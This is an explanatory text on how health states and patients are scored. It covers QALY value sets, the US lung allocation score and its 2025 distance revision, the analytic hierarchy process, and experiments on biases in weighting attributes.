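Patients often rate their own condition higher than healthy people do. In a 1978 Canadian study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the general public gave a lifetime on kidney dialysis an average score of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Patients learn new ways to do things and find new sources of pleasure, but healthy people tend to think about the moment of loss and forget that they would adjust.

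Disability advocates object that low public scores make disabled people's lives count for less. Keeping a dialysis patient alive for ten years gains 3.9 QALYs by the public's score, compared with 5.6 by the patients' own. But using patients' scores would also make a cure appear less valuable, especially when patients have adapted well to their condition. A transplant that restored full health for ten years would gain 6.1 QALYs by the public's score and only 4.4 by the patients'.

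Defenders of public scores add that some people adapt by lowering their hopes, which is a poor reason to spend less on prevention. This argument is somewhat convincing for a person who has stopped wanting to go out, but much less so for one who has found a good way of getting around, and a score cannot show which kind of adaptation has occurred. One compromise is to tell members of the public how people with the condition actually live before asking them to rate it. This corrects healthy people's mistakes about daily life without asking patients to put a low value on their own cure.

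### One patient, several scores

The man with the bad hip scores 0.62 on the Health Utilities Index and 0.69 on the three-level EQ-5D. The questionnaires cover different attributes, the interviewers asked different questions, and the respondents lived in different countries.

The same answers can produce different scores, depending on the value set. Cheng and colleagues scored the five-level EQ-5D answers of 7,169 adults in a 2017 health survey of England in several ways. The average was 0.891 with the new UK value set, 0.885 with the rejected English one, and 0.833 with the conversion to the old scores that NICE used until August. The first two averages are nearly equal because most people were in good health. Among those who described their health as very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new UK set and 0.313 with the English one, mainly because the new set subtracts more for severe pain.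 The choice between these two sets would therefore matter little in a survey of the general population, but could matter a great deal in evaluating a drug for patients who spend years in severe pain.

NICE deals with the problem by requiring the same questionnaire and value set in every standard adult appraisal, so companies cannot choose the instrument that gives their product the best result. The comparison can still be unfair to some treatments, because the shared instrument may omit the attribute they improve. A person who is completely blind but otherwise well scores 0.47 on the Health Utilities Index. EQ-5D has no question about sight, so a blind person who manages daily life without difficulty, pain or anxiety scores 1. Restoring that person's sight would gain 0.53 QALYs a year on the Health Utilities Index and none on EQ-5D.

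## Deciding who gets a donor lung: the US allocation score

Health services use EQ-5D to compare treatments for large groups, but the US system for allocating donor lungs has to choose between individual patients, some of whom will die if they keep waiting. Since March 2023 it has ranked them with an additive model. Each patient can earn a total of up to 100 points across nine attributes, and the patient with the most points gets the first offer. The model's designers drew on a survey, a study of the old rules and computer simulations to set the weights, and officials have revised the score twice since. The second revision raised one weight from 10 to 15 percent, but it changed the trade-off between distance and survival far more than one would expect from that increase.

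### From 36 classes to one score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for allocating organs. Its old rules sorted lung patients into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor's hospital. Everyone in one class got an offer before anyone in the next, and medical need decided the order only within a class. One boundary was at 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres). Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, point out that a much sicker patient at 251 nautical miles could not move ahead of one at 249.

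The Composite Allocation Score replaced the classes on March 9, 2023, as Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect* (2023) announced. A large advantage on one attribute can now make up for a small disadvantage on another.

| Attribute | Weight | How a patient earned points in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 25 | 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24, where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant |
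| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 25 × s/1,826, where s is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the five years after a transplant |
| Blood type | 5 | More points for types that match fewer donors |
| Antibodies | 5 | 5 × (100^p − 1)/99, where p is the share of donors whose tissue the patient's immune system would attack |
| Height | 5 | The same formula, where p is the share of donors of the wrong size |
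| Age | 20 | All 20 for anyone who joined the list before turning 18 |
| Past donation | 5 | All 5 for anyone who donated an organ while alive |
| Travel efficiency | 5 | Fewer points at greater distances, to reflect the cost of travel |
| Proximity efficiency | 5 | Fewer points at greater distances, to reflect time, effort and risk in transit |

The last two attributes together form "placement efficiency", with a weight of 10 percent.

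The value function for survival without a transplant is a curve that gets steeper as expected survival falls. A patient whose expected survival drops from 365 days to 335 gains 0.3 points, while one who drops from 31 days to 1 gains 6. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve as fair, because a lost day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone who can wait four days, but only 1 percent for someone who can wait 100. The function for survival after a transplant is a straight line, because the aim there was to get the most use out of each lung, and one extra day of life adds as much as any other.

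Adding the points is harder to justify for the biological attributes. Suppose antibodies rule out half of all donors for one patient, and height independently rules out 80 percent. Only one donor in ten is suitable, and the patient gets 0.45 + 1.96, or 2.4 points. Another patient, whose antibodies alone rule out 90 percent of donors, has the same chance of a match but gets 3.1 points. In November 2025 a representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, likewise said that the disadvantages of short patients with blood type O multiply, according to minutes published by OPTN (2025).

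### What the old rules implied and what 196 people wanted

The OPTN's lung committee, made up mainly of transplant specialists, first wanted to know what weights the old classes implied. A revealed preference analysis finds the weights that make a single score match existing decisions as closely as possible. For lungs from adult donors, the old order resembled a score with 81 percent of its weight on distance, 10 percent on medical priority, 5 percent on blood type and 4 percent on age. Nobody had chosen the 81 percent figure, which was so high because the old rules sorted patients by distance first, and an additive model can imitate that only if distance outweighs almost everything else.

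The committee then invited patients, families and transplant professionals to compare attributes in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process. By October 2020, 196 people had responded. They favoured children, survival before and after a transplant, and patients who are hard to match. They ranked efficiency and past donation lower, although respondents from the organisations that recover organs cared more about efficiency.

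Several of the final weights follow these answers: about 25 percent for each kind of survival, 20 percent for children and 10 percent for efficiency. Miller and Alcorn also report about 40 percent for the biological attributes and 12 percent for past donation. These figures total 132 percent, so they cannot all come from one set of weights.

### How comparisons in pairs become weights

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. A participant compares two attributes at a time, stating how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). In an invented example, someone judges survival without a transplant to be twice as important as survival after one, and six times as important as efficiency. They judge survival after a transplant to be four times as important as efficiency. Each entry in the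 table below is the row's importance divided by the column's.

| | Survival without | Survival after | Efficiency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Survival after | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.09 |

The answers do not quite agree, since two times four is eight, not six. The analyst therefore looks for the weights that best fit the whole table. With three attributes, the analyst multiplies the entries in each row and takes the cube root, which gives 2.29, 1.26 and 0.35, then divides each result by their sum. For larger tables, Saaty used the principal eigenvector. This is a set of weights for which, in every row, multiplying each table entry by its column's weight and adding the products gives the row's own weight times the same constant, λ.

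The constant λ also measures how consistent the answers are. If they agree perfectly, λ equals the number of attributes, n; otherwise it is larger. Saaty's consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). The analyst divides this by the average index for tables of random answers, which is about 0.58 for three attributes. If this ratio exceeds 0.1, the analyst by convention asks the participant to reconsider. In the example, λ is 3.009 and the ratio is about 0.01. If the participant had called survival without a transplant and efficiency equally important, and kept the other two answers, λ would be 3.5 and the ratio 0.43.

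A participant can pass this check and still give weights that mean little, because a weight depends on the range it covers. The committee had planned to count survival in the first year after a transplant. After the exercise closed, it extended this to five years, partly because some participants had complained that one year was too short, but it kept the weight at about a quarter. One more month of expected life after a transplant would have added 2.1 points on the one-year scale, but adds 0.4 on the five-year scale. Miller and Alcorn do not report asking participants whether the longer range deserved a larger weight.

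### When a copy changes the winner

Analysts also use the analytic hierarchy process to score the options themselves, and this use started the dispute over rank reversal. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example with three options, A, B and C, and three equally weighted attributes. The options compare as 1 : 9 : 1 on the first attribute, 9 : 1 : 1 on the second and 8 : 9 : 1 on the third. Saaty's method turns each set of ratios into shares that add up to 1, so B gets 9/11, or 0.82, on the first attribute. Belton and Gear then added a fourth option, D, an exact copy of B.

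| Option | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D | | 0.29 |

B ranks first until D, a copy of B, joins the list. A then ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed. B's share of the points on its best attribute falls from 0.82 to 0.45 because it now splits them with D, while A's share on its own best attribute falls only from 0.82 to 0.75.

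Belton and Gear proposed giving the best option on each attribute a score of 1, which keeps B ahead of A when the copy is added. A new option can still reorder the old ones if it sets a new best on an attribute, as could happen at the Brisbane hospital, which scored its projects in much the same way. In 1990 James Dyer, who later wrote with Smith on value functions, argued more broadly that the method's rankings were arbitrary even before anyone added an option, because people weighted the attributes without considering the range of performance each weight covered.

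Saaty and his colleagues replied that reversals can be reasonable, because people may value something less when there is more of it. A shopper might prefer one hat to another until she sees a rack full of the first. For decisions where scarcity should not matter, they recommended rating each option against fixed standards, so that its score does not depend on the other options.

This is a reasonable answer about copies, but a weaker one to Dyer's complaint about weights. Scarcity of that kind should not affect who gets a lung, since adding a third patient to the list is no reason to reverse the order of the first two. The lung score avoids such reversals because it calculates each patient's points from fixed formulas. Its designers used pairwise comparisons only to set the weights, and Dyer's complaint applies to that step.

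### Choosing weights by their results

The committee considered more than the exercise when it set the weights. The national registry simulated patients and donors under different weights to estimate who would receive a lung and who would die waiting. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied machine learning to the same kind of data to map how far one outcome could improve before another got worse.

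The analysis suggested that a weight above 10 percent on blood type would overcompensate, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B. The committee settled on 5 percent. Raising the weight on being a child above 20 percent barely improved children's transplant rates. The committee gave past donors a weight of 5 percent instead of the 12 percent participants had favoured, because past donors very rarely need a lung and a higher weight would have meant lowering the weight on another attribute.

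The final round of simulations compared the old rules with six sets of weights, four of which appear below. "Equal" means that survival without a transplant has the same weight as survival after one, and "double" means that it has twice as much.

| Rules | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs likely to go by air | Recipients who died within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
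| Old classes | 435 | 195 | 81.3% | 23.4% |
| Efficiency 10%, equal | 260 | 353 | 79.0% | 23.4% |
| Efficiency 15%, equal | 269 | 283 | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| Efficiency 20%, equal | 280 | 236 | 69.4% | 24.1% |
| Efficiency 10%, double | 231 | 345 | 78.2% | 23.7% |

The committee gave efficiency a weight of 10 percent and weighted the survival measures equally. Compared with a 15 percent weight on efficiency, this meant nine fewer deaths and 70 more nautical miles of travel.

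The choice of equal weights is harder to follow. Miller and Alcorn say it gave the best combined survival before and after a transplant, but the double weights led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. With the double weights, the share of recipients who died within two years was only about 0.27 percentage points higher. That increase would cancel out the 29 avoided deaths only if the simulation included more than 10,000 transplants.

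Used this way, weights are settings that someone adjusts until the results look acceptable. The value judgement is in choosing among the results, and people can understand a choice that weighs nine deaths against 70 nautical miles. How well the approach works depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### Deaths fell and lungs travelled farther

By November 2025 the median travel distance was about 500 nautical miles, according to the committee's chair in minutes from OPTN (2025), well above the 353 that the simulation had predicted.

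Deaths on the waiting list probably fell by more than the predicted 40 percent, although the evidence is thin. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* reports on a conference presentation by Mary Raddawi of Columbia University, whose team analysed 24,368 patients who had joined the list since February 2015. The article puts the fall at 75 percent, but also says patients were three times less likely to die, which would be a fall of two thirds. Because the analysis compares different periods, changes other than the score could also have contributed. For example, surgeons were using more lungs from donors whose hearts had stopped, and machines that preserve lungs outside the body allowed longer journeys.

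Blood type was the first problem. A patient of any blood type can receive a lung from a type O donor, but type O patients can receive only type O lungs. The old classes put patients with the donor's own blood type ahead of other compatible patients, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. The new score instead gave points for blood type, using the same curve as for antibodies and height. On that curve, a patient who can accept about half of all donors, as type O patients can, gets only about 0.45 points out of 5. No other blood type is harder to match, so more than 90 percent of the attribute's weight had no effect. A type AB patient, who got 0 points for blood type, would tie with a type O patient expected to live the full 365 days if the AB patient was expected to live about 325 days.

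Transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the launch, according to a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution. On September 27, 2023, the OPTN changed the scale but kept the weight at 5 percent. Type O patients now got all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB still none. A type AB patient now needed an expected survival of about 166 days to draw level with the same type O patient. The committee's vice chair later cited this correction as an example of how powerful a change of scale can be.

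OPTN (2025) compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the score began. Death rates on the waiting list fell significantly for patients with blood types O and B. Patients of every blood type received transplants at a higher rate and waited less, but type O patients gained least and so fell further behind the others. More type O lungs went to patients with other blood types than before 2023, and some of those recipients were not especially ill.

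### An emergency vote over skipped patients

In October 2025 the committee planned to help type O patients by revising the blood-type points again. Meanwhile, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, had pointed out that the local organisations that recover organs were increasingly skipping patients on the list. About 15 percent of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. The OPTN's board decided to address the skipping first, since it could undermine any change to the points.

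HRSA connected the rise in skipping to the 2023 score because the rise began at the same time and was greatest in regions such as the Northeast and Midwest, where the new rules had changed allocation most. OPTN (2025) reported that the number of hospitals on the list for each donor had also grown by half, which made the list slower to work through. More weight on distance would put fewer hospitals near the top.

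The committee asked for simulations of three new distance scales on November 13 and reviewed the results four days later. With the second scale and a weight of 15 percent, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the first 25 patients came from a median of 14 hospitals, down from 16. Deaths rose slightly, though within the simulation's margin of error. Transplant rates fell slightly for children and might also fall for very short patients, whose rates were already the lowest.

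Twelve members voted to keep the score unchanged and continue monitoring the trend, and nobody on the committee supported a change. The vice chair then asked which scale they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose the second scale at 15 percent, and three abstained. On November 20 the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). It took effect on May 7, 2026.

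### 400 nautical miles against 1,000

To make room for the extra five points, the OPTN cut all the other weights in proportion. Each of the two survival weights, for example, fell from 25 to 23.61. The OPTN also merged the two distance scales into a new one. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) give the following points.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Old points (out of 10) | New points (out of 15) |
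|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 700 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The old points fell slowly over the distances that most lungs travel, so a patient 1,000 nautical miles away still got about 70 percent of the maximum. The new points hardly change between 100 and 400 nautical miles, then fall steeply. A patient at 1,000 nautical miles gets fewer points for distance than before, even though the attribute's weight has gone up.

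If two patients differ only in their distance from the donor, one at 400 nautical miles and the other at 1,000, the nearer patient used to lead by 1.25 points and now leads by 9. Most of the increase came from the new scale. If the OPTN had raised the weight to 15 percent but kept the old scales, the lead would have been only 1.9 points.

Converting these points into days of life makes them easier to judge. Suppose the nearer patient can expect to live through all 365 days of the next year without a transplant, and so gets no points for urgency. The more distant patient draws level with an expected survival of d days. Under the old rules,

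25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24 = 1.25.

This means that 25^(1 − d/365) is 2.2. Taking logarithms, 1 − d/365 is 0.245, so d is about 275 days. Under the new rules,

23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24 = 9,

and d is about 102 days. The more distant patient used to need an expected loss of three months from the coming year to draw level, and now needs a loss of nearly nine.

The change can reverse the order of two patients with very different needs. If the nearer patient is expected to live 300 days and the more distant one 150, the more distant patient used to lead by 3.8 points and now trails by 4.2. If the nearer patient is expected to live less than about 52 days, no level of urgency lets a patient 1,000 nautical miles away catch up, whereas the old limit was about six days.

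The same 600-nautical-mile difference in distance used to count as much as 92 days of expected survival after a transplant, and now counts as much as 696 days. It also now outweighs having blood type O rather than AB, which is worth 4.72 points under the new rules. Before the change, that difference in blood type counted four times as much as the distance.

None of this is visible in the percentages. The board's resolution states that efficiency's weight rises to 15 percent and that the other attributes' weights fall by a combined 5 percentage points, but it does not describe the new scale. The OPTN's public summary lists the old and new weights in two tables and mentions that a new scale replaces the old ones, but it does not give the new scale's numbers. Opponents also focused on the weights. William Simmons, a patient who wrote that he had almost died waiting for his transplant, objected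 to the removal of "five points" from categories describing a patient's medical condition.

The committee knew about the scale, since its vice chair warned on November 13 that a steeper one could push the system back towards the old circles around each donor. The simulated effect on deaths was small despite the large change in the trade-off, perhaps because patients who miss out on a distant lung can often wait for a closer one. But neither the minutes nor the board's paper states how much survival 600 nautical miles of distance should outweigh.

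### The case for the change and the objections

The board's main reason was compliance, since a ranking has little effect if the people who offer the organs do not follow it. HRSA's data suggested that skipping had affected about 90 percent of patients on the waiting list. HRSA also said that skipping exposed the OPTN to lawsuits, which diverted money from patients. Skipping had recently declined, but the board discussed whether the decline would last once scrutiny eased.

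The committee doubted that distance was the cause. A representative of one organ recovery organisation said it had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit and one because of a late refusal. Another member calculated that offering a lung to 20 patients in turn could take at least 11 hours, allowing an initial hour and then half an hour for each reply. Moving the hospitals closer would not shorten that time. The simulations could not show whether distance was the cause, because they did not model whether people would follow the list.

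HRSA suggested changing the score first and checking the results after about two months. That is a reasonable test for skipping but a poor one for deaths. A registry representative warned that deaths on the lung waiting list are rare enough that a real increase might not be statistically detectable in so short a time. The representative added that patients could also be much sicker by the time they reached surgery, which the death rate would not show.

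The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, complained in February that the board had acted without clearly informing the public or engaging patients. Sinha argued that a measure that took six months to introduce could hardly have been an emergency one. The directors of Tampa General Hospital's lung transplant programme expect the change to harm older patients with scarred lungs. These patients already get fewer points for survival after a transplant, and their disease can worsen quickly, so they may depend on offers from far away. The directors also noted that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers.

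An anonymous transplant physician, commenting in May 2026, wrote that skipping had already fallen back to its level from before the 2023 score was introduced. If so, it fell before the new weights could have had any effect, which supports the committee's preference for enforcing the existing rules. Skipping could still rise again once the pressure eases.

Sinha proposed that, if the board kept the 15 percent, it should take all five points from children, whose lead he considered insurmountable even with 15 points instead of 20. The formulas do not support his claim about that lead, because under the original weights an adult close to death can earn up to 25 points for urgency, while a child under 12 gets a fixed score of less than 2 unless a review board grants an exception.

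The public could comment until July 3, 2026, and the board was due to vote again after that, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*. No result appears to have been published by early December. The emergency change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

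## Experiments on how people set weights

The argument over the lung score was mostly about its weights and hardly about the new distance scale. Laboratory experiments suggest that people commonly think about weights this way. They readily assign weights, but these depend too little on the range of outcomes and shift with how the analyst asks, how finely the attributes are divided and which number comes first. Researchers still disagree about whether people have weights in mind before anyone asks.

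### Four methods for the same nuclear waste sites

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight attributes for comparing US nuclear waste sites, the problem Department of Energy managers had faced in 1986. The participants used swing weighting, trade-off weighting, pricing out and the ratio method. In the ratio method, people pick the least important attribute and say how many times as important each of the others is.

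If people had stable weights and reported them accurately, all four methods would give the same result. Borcherding and colleagues first checked whether each person's answers within each method were consistent. Someone who ranks harm to communities above harm to scenery, for example, should not then give numbers that imply the reverse. Answers were least consistent with the trade-off method.

Borcherding and colleagues then compared the weights from different methods. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, report that the pricing-out weights did not correlate with those from any other method, while ratio and swing weights had the highest correlation. But the participants' pricing-out weights were the closest to those of the Department of Energy's managers. The ratio and swing methods had been quite consistent, but their weights matched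 the managers' so badly that Borcherding and colleagues doubted the methods' usefulness.

The match with the managers' trade-offs is weak evidence for pricing out, because the managers had set them by the same method. Participants who used pricing out were answering the same kind of question, which alone could explain the agreement. Also, no fact about the sites makes the managers' trade-offs correct.

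There is still reason to suspect the ratings, because people seldom use very low numbers. The managers priced the worst harm to communities at 25 times the worst harm to historical and cultural sites. To express that ratio in swing weighting, someone who gives communities 100 would have to give historical sites 4. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, only 2 percent of participants went below 10 in swing weighting. Ratings between 10 and 100 cannot express a ratio above 10 to 1.

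Borcherding and colleagues recommend combining the trade-off method with pricing out, and having an analyst work through contradictions in the trade-offs with the person. However, Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe surveys in which people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. Dividing those amounts by the number of birds would give a price per bird almost 100 times higher for 2,000 birds than for 200,000.

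### Too little adjustment when the range changes

If an attribute's range widens, its weight should rise. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their judgements less than the theory requires. The shortfall appeared with direct ratio judgements and, to a smaller extent, with a regression procedure, in which people judge whole options and the analyst finds the weights that best fit those judgements. Letting people rely on the range they intuitively had in mind did not give better weights.

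Von Nitzsch and Weber suggest that people start from a general sense of how important an attribute is, based on past experience, and then adjust it too little. In his 1995 experiments, Gregory Fischer found the same problem with direct ratings of importance, while swing and trade-off weights followed the ranges more closely. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, conclude from their review that no method had yet made people adjust fully.

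Just showing people the ranges may not help. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had people use the analytic hierarchy process, the pairwise comparison method used in the lung survey, and showed the ranges to only some of them. On the standard scale, people who saw the ranges judged their top attribute 3.9 times as important as the next, compared with 3.8 times for those who did not. The test is imperfect because everyone saw the ranges while using the other methods, so people who were not shown them here may have remembered them.

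Partial adjustment can be enough for a particular decision. In the invented hospital example, doubling the range for recovery time means its swing rating should rise from 100 to 200, with beds still at 60. Plan A still ranks first if the managers raise the rating to at least 140, which is 40 percent of the necessary adjustment. If they raise it less than that, they choose a different plan, although their preferences have not changed.

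### Splitting an attribute changes its weight

In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked people to weight the same objectives in more or less detail. People gave an objective more weight when it was broken down into more attributes, an effect called the splitting bias. Morton and Fasolo connect it to a general habit of spreading things fairly evenly over the available categories, which also affects how people assign probabilities.

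In one example from *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), a group weighted two objectives directly and gave the second an average weight of 0.53. When the same group instead weighted two parts of the first objective and four parts of the second, the weights of the four parts added up to 0.64.

Group averages can mislead here. One member of that group gave the second objective nearly the same weight both ways, 0.77 when weighting it directly and 0.79 when weighting it in parts. Pöyhönen criticises the earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. When Pöyhönen and colleagues looked at individuals, they found that splitting an attribute did change the weights, but it could lower the attribute's weight as well as raise it.

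The rank-order centroid, a formula for turning ranks into weights, shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager's true weights are 0.6 for recovery and 0.4 for beds. The formula uses only their order and gives recovery 0.75 and beds 0.25. If the analyst splits beds into two equal parts, those parts get a combined weight of 0.39. If the analyst splits recovery instead, each half has a true weight of 0.3, so beds move up to first place and get 0.61. Recovery falls from 0.75 to 0.39, even though the manager has been consistent throughout. Pöyhönen argues that many people's ratings carry little more information than a ranking, and so produce similar errors.

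Grouping attributes also affects their weights. Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987), in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, had 37 non-experts weight attributes for comparing nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. People can weight all the attributes at once, or first weight broad groups and then the attributes within each group. With groups, the analyst multiplies the two sets of weights, which tends to make the final weights more unequal. If someone judges one group twice as important as another, and one attribute in each group twice as important as the other, the largest weight is four times the smallest, a ratio the same person might not have chosen when weighting all the attributes together.

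Prices per unit offer some protection against the effects of splitting an attribute. The Department of Energy divided deaths before closure into eight attributes but used only two prices, one for workers and one for the public. Dividing the deaths into sixteen attributes at the same prices would have left every site's total unchanged.

### One person, five sets of weights

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran their experiment over the internet with 407 people, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs they might realistically take and chose two to five attributes, such as salary or job security. They then weighted the attributes with five methods in random order. The table shows the range of group averages for the ratio of the top attribute's weight to the second's.

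| Method | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Analytic hierarchy process, standard scale | 3.76–3.93 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, alternative scale | 2.17–2.44 |
| Ratio method, starting from 10 | 1.46–1.83 |
| Trade-off | 1.36–1.56 |
| Direct points | 1.31–1.62 |
| Swing, starting from 100 | 1.23–1.45 |

With only two attributes, a ratio of 3.8 gives the top one a weight of 0.79, while a ratio of 1.35 gives it 0.57.

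The two versions of the analytic hierarchy process used the same words but assigned them different numbers. "Strongly more important" counted as 5 on the standard scale and 2.33 on the alternative one. People chose it about as often on both, in 22 and 18 percent of comparisons. If they had been thinking about the numbers, they would have needed stronger words on the alternative scale to express the same ratio. The designer of the scale therefore decides whether "strongly more important" means a weight of 0.83 or 0.70.

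People also favored round numbers, with 62 percent using only multiples of ten in swing weighting and 44 percent in the ratio method. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who works up from 10 in the ratio method and scores four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. Working down from 100 in swing weighting, the same person might score them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the top attribute's weight is 0.50 with the ratio method and 0.29 with swing weighting.

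The trade-off method, which asks for no ratings, had different problems. Of 373 people, only 36 answered with perfect consistency, and all 36 had said that every attribute was equally important. Another 35 gave answers that implied a weight of zero for an attribute they had chosen themselves. For example, a person gives salary zero weight by saying that a job with the highest salary and the worst prospects is no better than one with the lowest salary and the worst prospects. Inconsistency also grew with the number of attributes, averaging 0.15 with three and 0.29 with five on a scale from 0 to 1.

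The participants worked without an analyst, and some had asked for worked examples that the researchers deliberately left out. Some of their attributes, such as job security, also have no continuous scale on which to find an exact match. The results apply more to online surveys than to workshops with a good facilitator.

### Which corrections help

Much of the recent work concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In the usual trade-off method, the analyst compares every other attribute with the most important one. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, predicted that this would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weights of those in between. They predicted the opposite when the least important attribute is the reference. In a test with 336 people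 choosing an apartment on three attributes, anchoring had a significant effect, and the "best-worst trade-off", which uses both references, reduced it.

This is good evidence that the choice of reference affects the answers. It is less clear that the combined method gives people the weights they would want, because a method that uses both references will tend to produce weights between the two results, whether or not the right answer is there. Nobody knows a person's true weights for an apartment, but an earlier experiment by Rezaei used a task with a known answer. Swing weighting and the method that starts from the least important attribute both gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the less important ones.

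Anchoring also affects value functions. An analyst who asks which number of beds is halfway in value between 5 and 25 may suggest a starting number. In the dissertation *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026), participants' value curves shifted with that number. Sun's article with Kroesen and Rezaei reports that leaving out the number, or adding a second one from the opposite direction, reduced the anchoring effect.

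Sun also studied status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. The bias still affected the weights people set, but building a value model greatly reduced its effect on their final choice. So a model can lead to a better decision than unaided judgement even when its weights contain some of the same bias.

Telling people about a bias seems to reduce it less reliably than changing the question does. Sun and colleagues cite several studies in which warnings or incentives had limited effects on anchoring. However, Pöyhönen found that people who had learned more about the method made smaller errors when attributes were split, but the groups were small and Pöyhönen calls the results very preliminary.

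The trade-off method has the best theoretical basis of the common methods, but people find exact matches hard to judge. De Almeida and colleagues designed a version called FITradeoff partly in response to the inconsistencies that Borcherding and colleagues had found, and described it in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* (2016). Instead of giving exact matches, people say only which of two options they prefer. Each answer rules out some sets of weights, and the questions stop when one option is best under all the remaining sets.

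The analyst would need to ask the hospital's managers only one question, whether they would rather cut recovery from 20 days to 12 or raise free beds from 5 to 25. If they prefer the faster recovery, the weight of beds must be less than 0.8 times the weight of recovery. Plan A leads whenever this ratio is below about 0.86, so the managers can choose it without settling on a weight. The method still relies on people correctly saying which option they prefer, and a person who hesitates over a question may answer it differently the next day.

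### When the wrong weights pick the right option

Differences in weights often leave the choice unchanged. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, all five methods put the same job first for 69 percent of people and ranked all three jobs in the same order for 56 percent. Any two methods other than the analytic hierarchy process agreed on the best job for 80 to 86 percent. That is reassuring for a rough comparison, but switching methods could have changed the recommended job for nearly a third of participants.

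*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) compared regression, trade-offs, the analytic hierarchy process, direct points and equal weights. The spread of weights was smallest with direct points and widest with the analytic hierarchy process. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the methods that asked people for judgements still ranked the options similarly.

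In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued, more radically, that it is often enough to choose sensible attributes and weight them equally. In one of their examples, predicting the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois, equal weights gave predictions that correlated 0.60 with actual grades. The correlation was 0.57 for weights fitted by regression and tested on new students, and averaged 0.33 for human judges. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they reflect chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

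Equal weights do well in such cases because the attributes move together. Strong applicants tend to have both good grades and good test scores, so the same people come out on top whichever counts more. For two attributes with the same spread, let the true weights be a and b, which sum to 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the attributes across the options. The correlation between the true totals and the equal-weight totals is then

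r = √[(1 + ρ) / (2(a² + b² + 2abρ))].

With true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives the following.

| Correlation between the attributes (ρ) | Correlation between the totals (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.9 | 0.36 |

Four-to-one weights and equal weights give almost the same totals when the attributes rise and fall together, but very different totals when a gain on one attribute usually means a loss on the other.

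Serious decisions tend to involve options of the second kind, because discarding the dominated options leaves ones with different strengths, like the cars in Stillwell and Edwards's example. If there are only two attributes, the remaining options rank in opposite orders on them. The three hospital plans are like this. The managers' weights rank them A, B, C, but equal weights reverse that order, giving totals of 0.475, 0.50 and 0.525.

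Dawes and Corrigan were also predicting outcomes that could later be checked, such as students' grades, so a set of weights could be shown to be wrong. No later event can show how many free beds a day of recovery should have been worth. Simulations have a related limitation. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* assumes that people's judgements contain random errors around their true weights. The experiments on ranges and splitting found that many people make errors in the same direction, and averaging more answers to the same question does not remove those errors.

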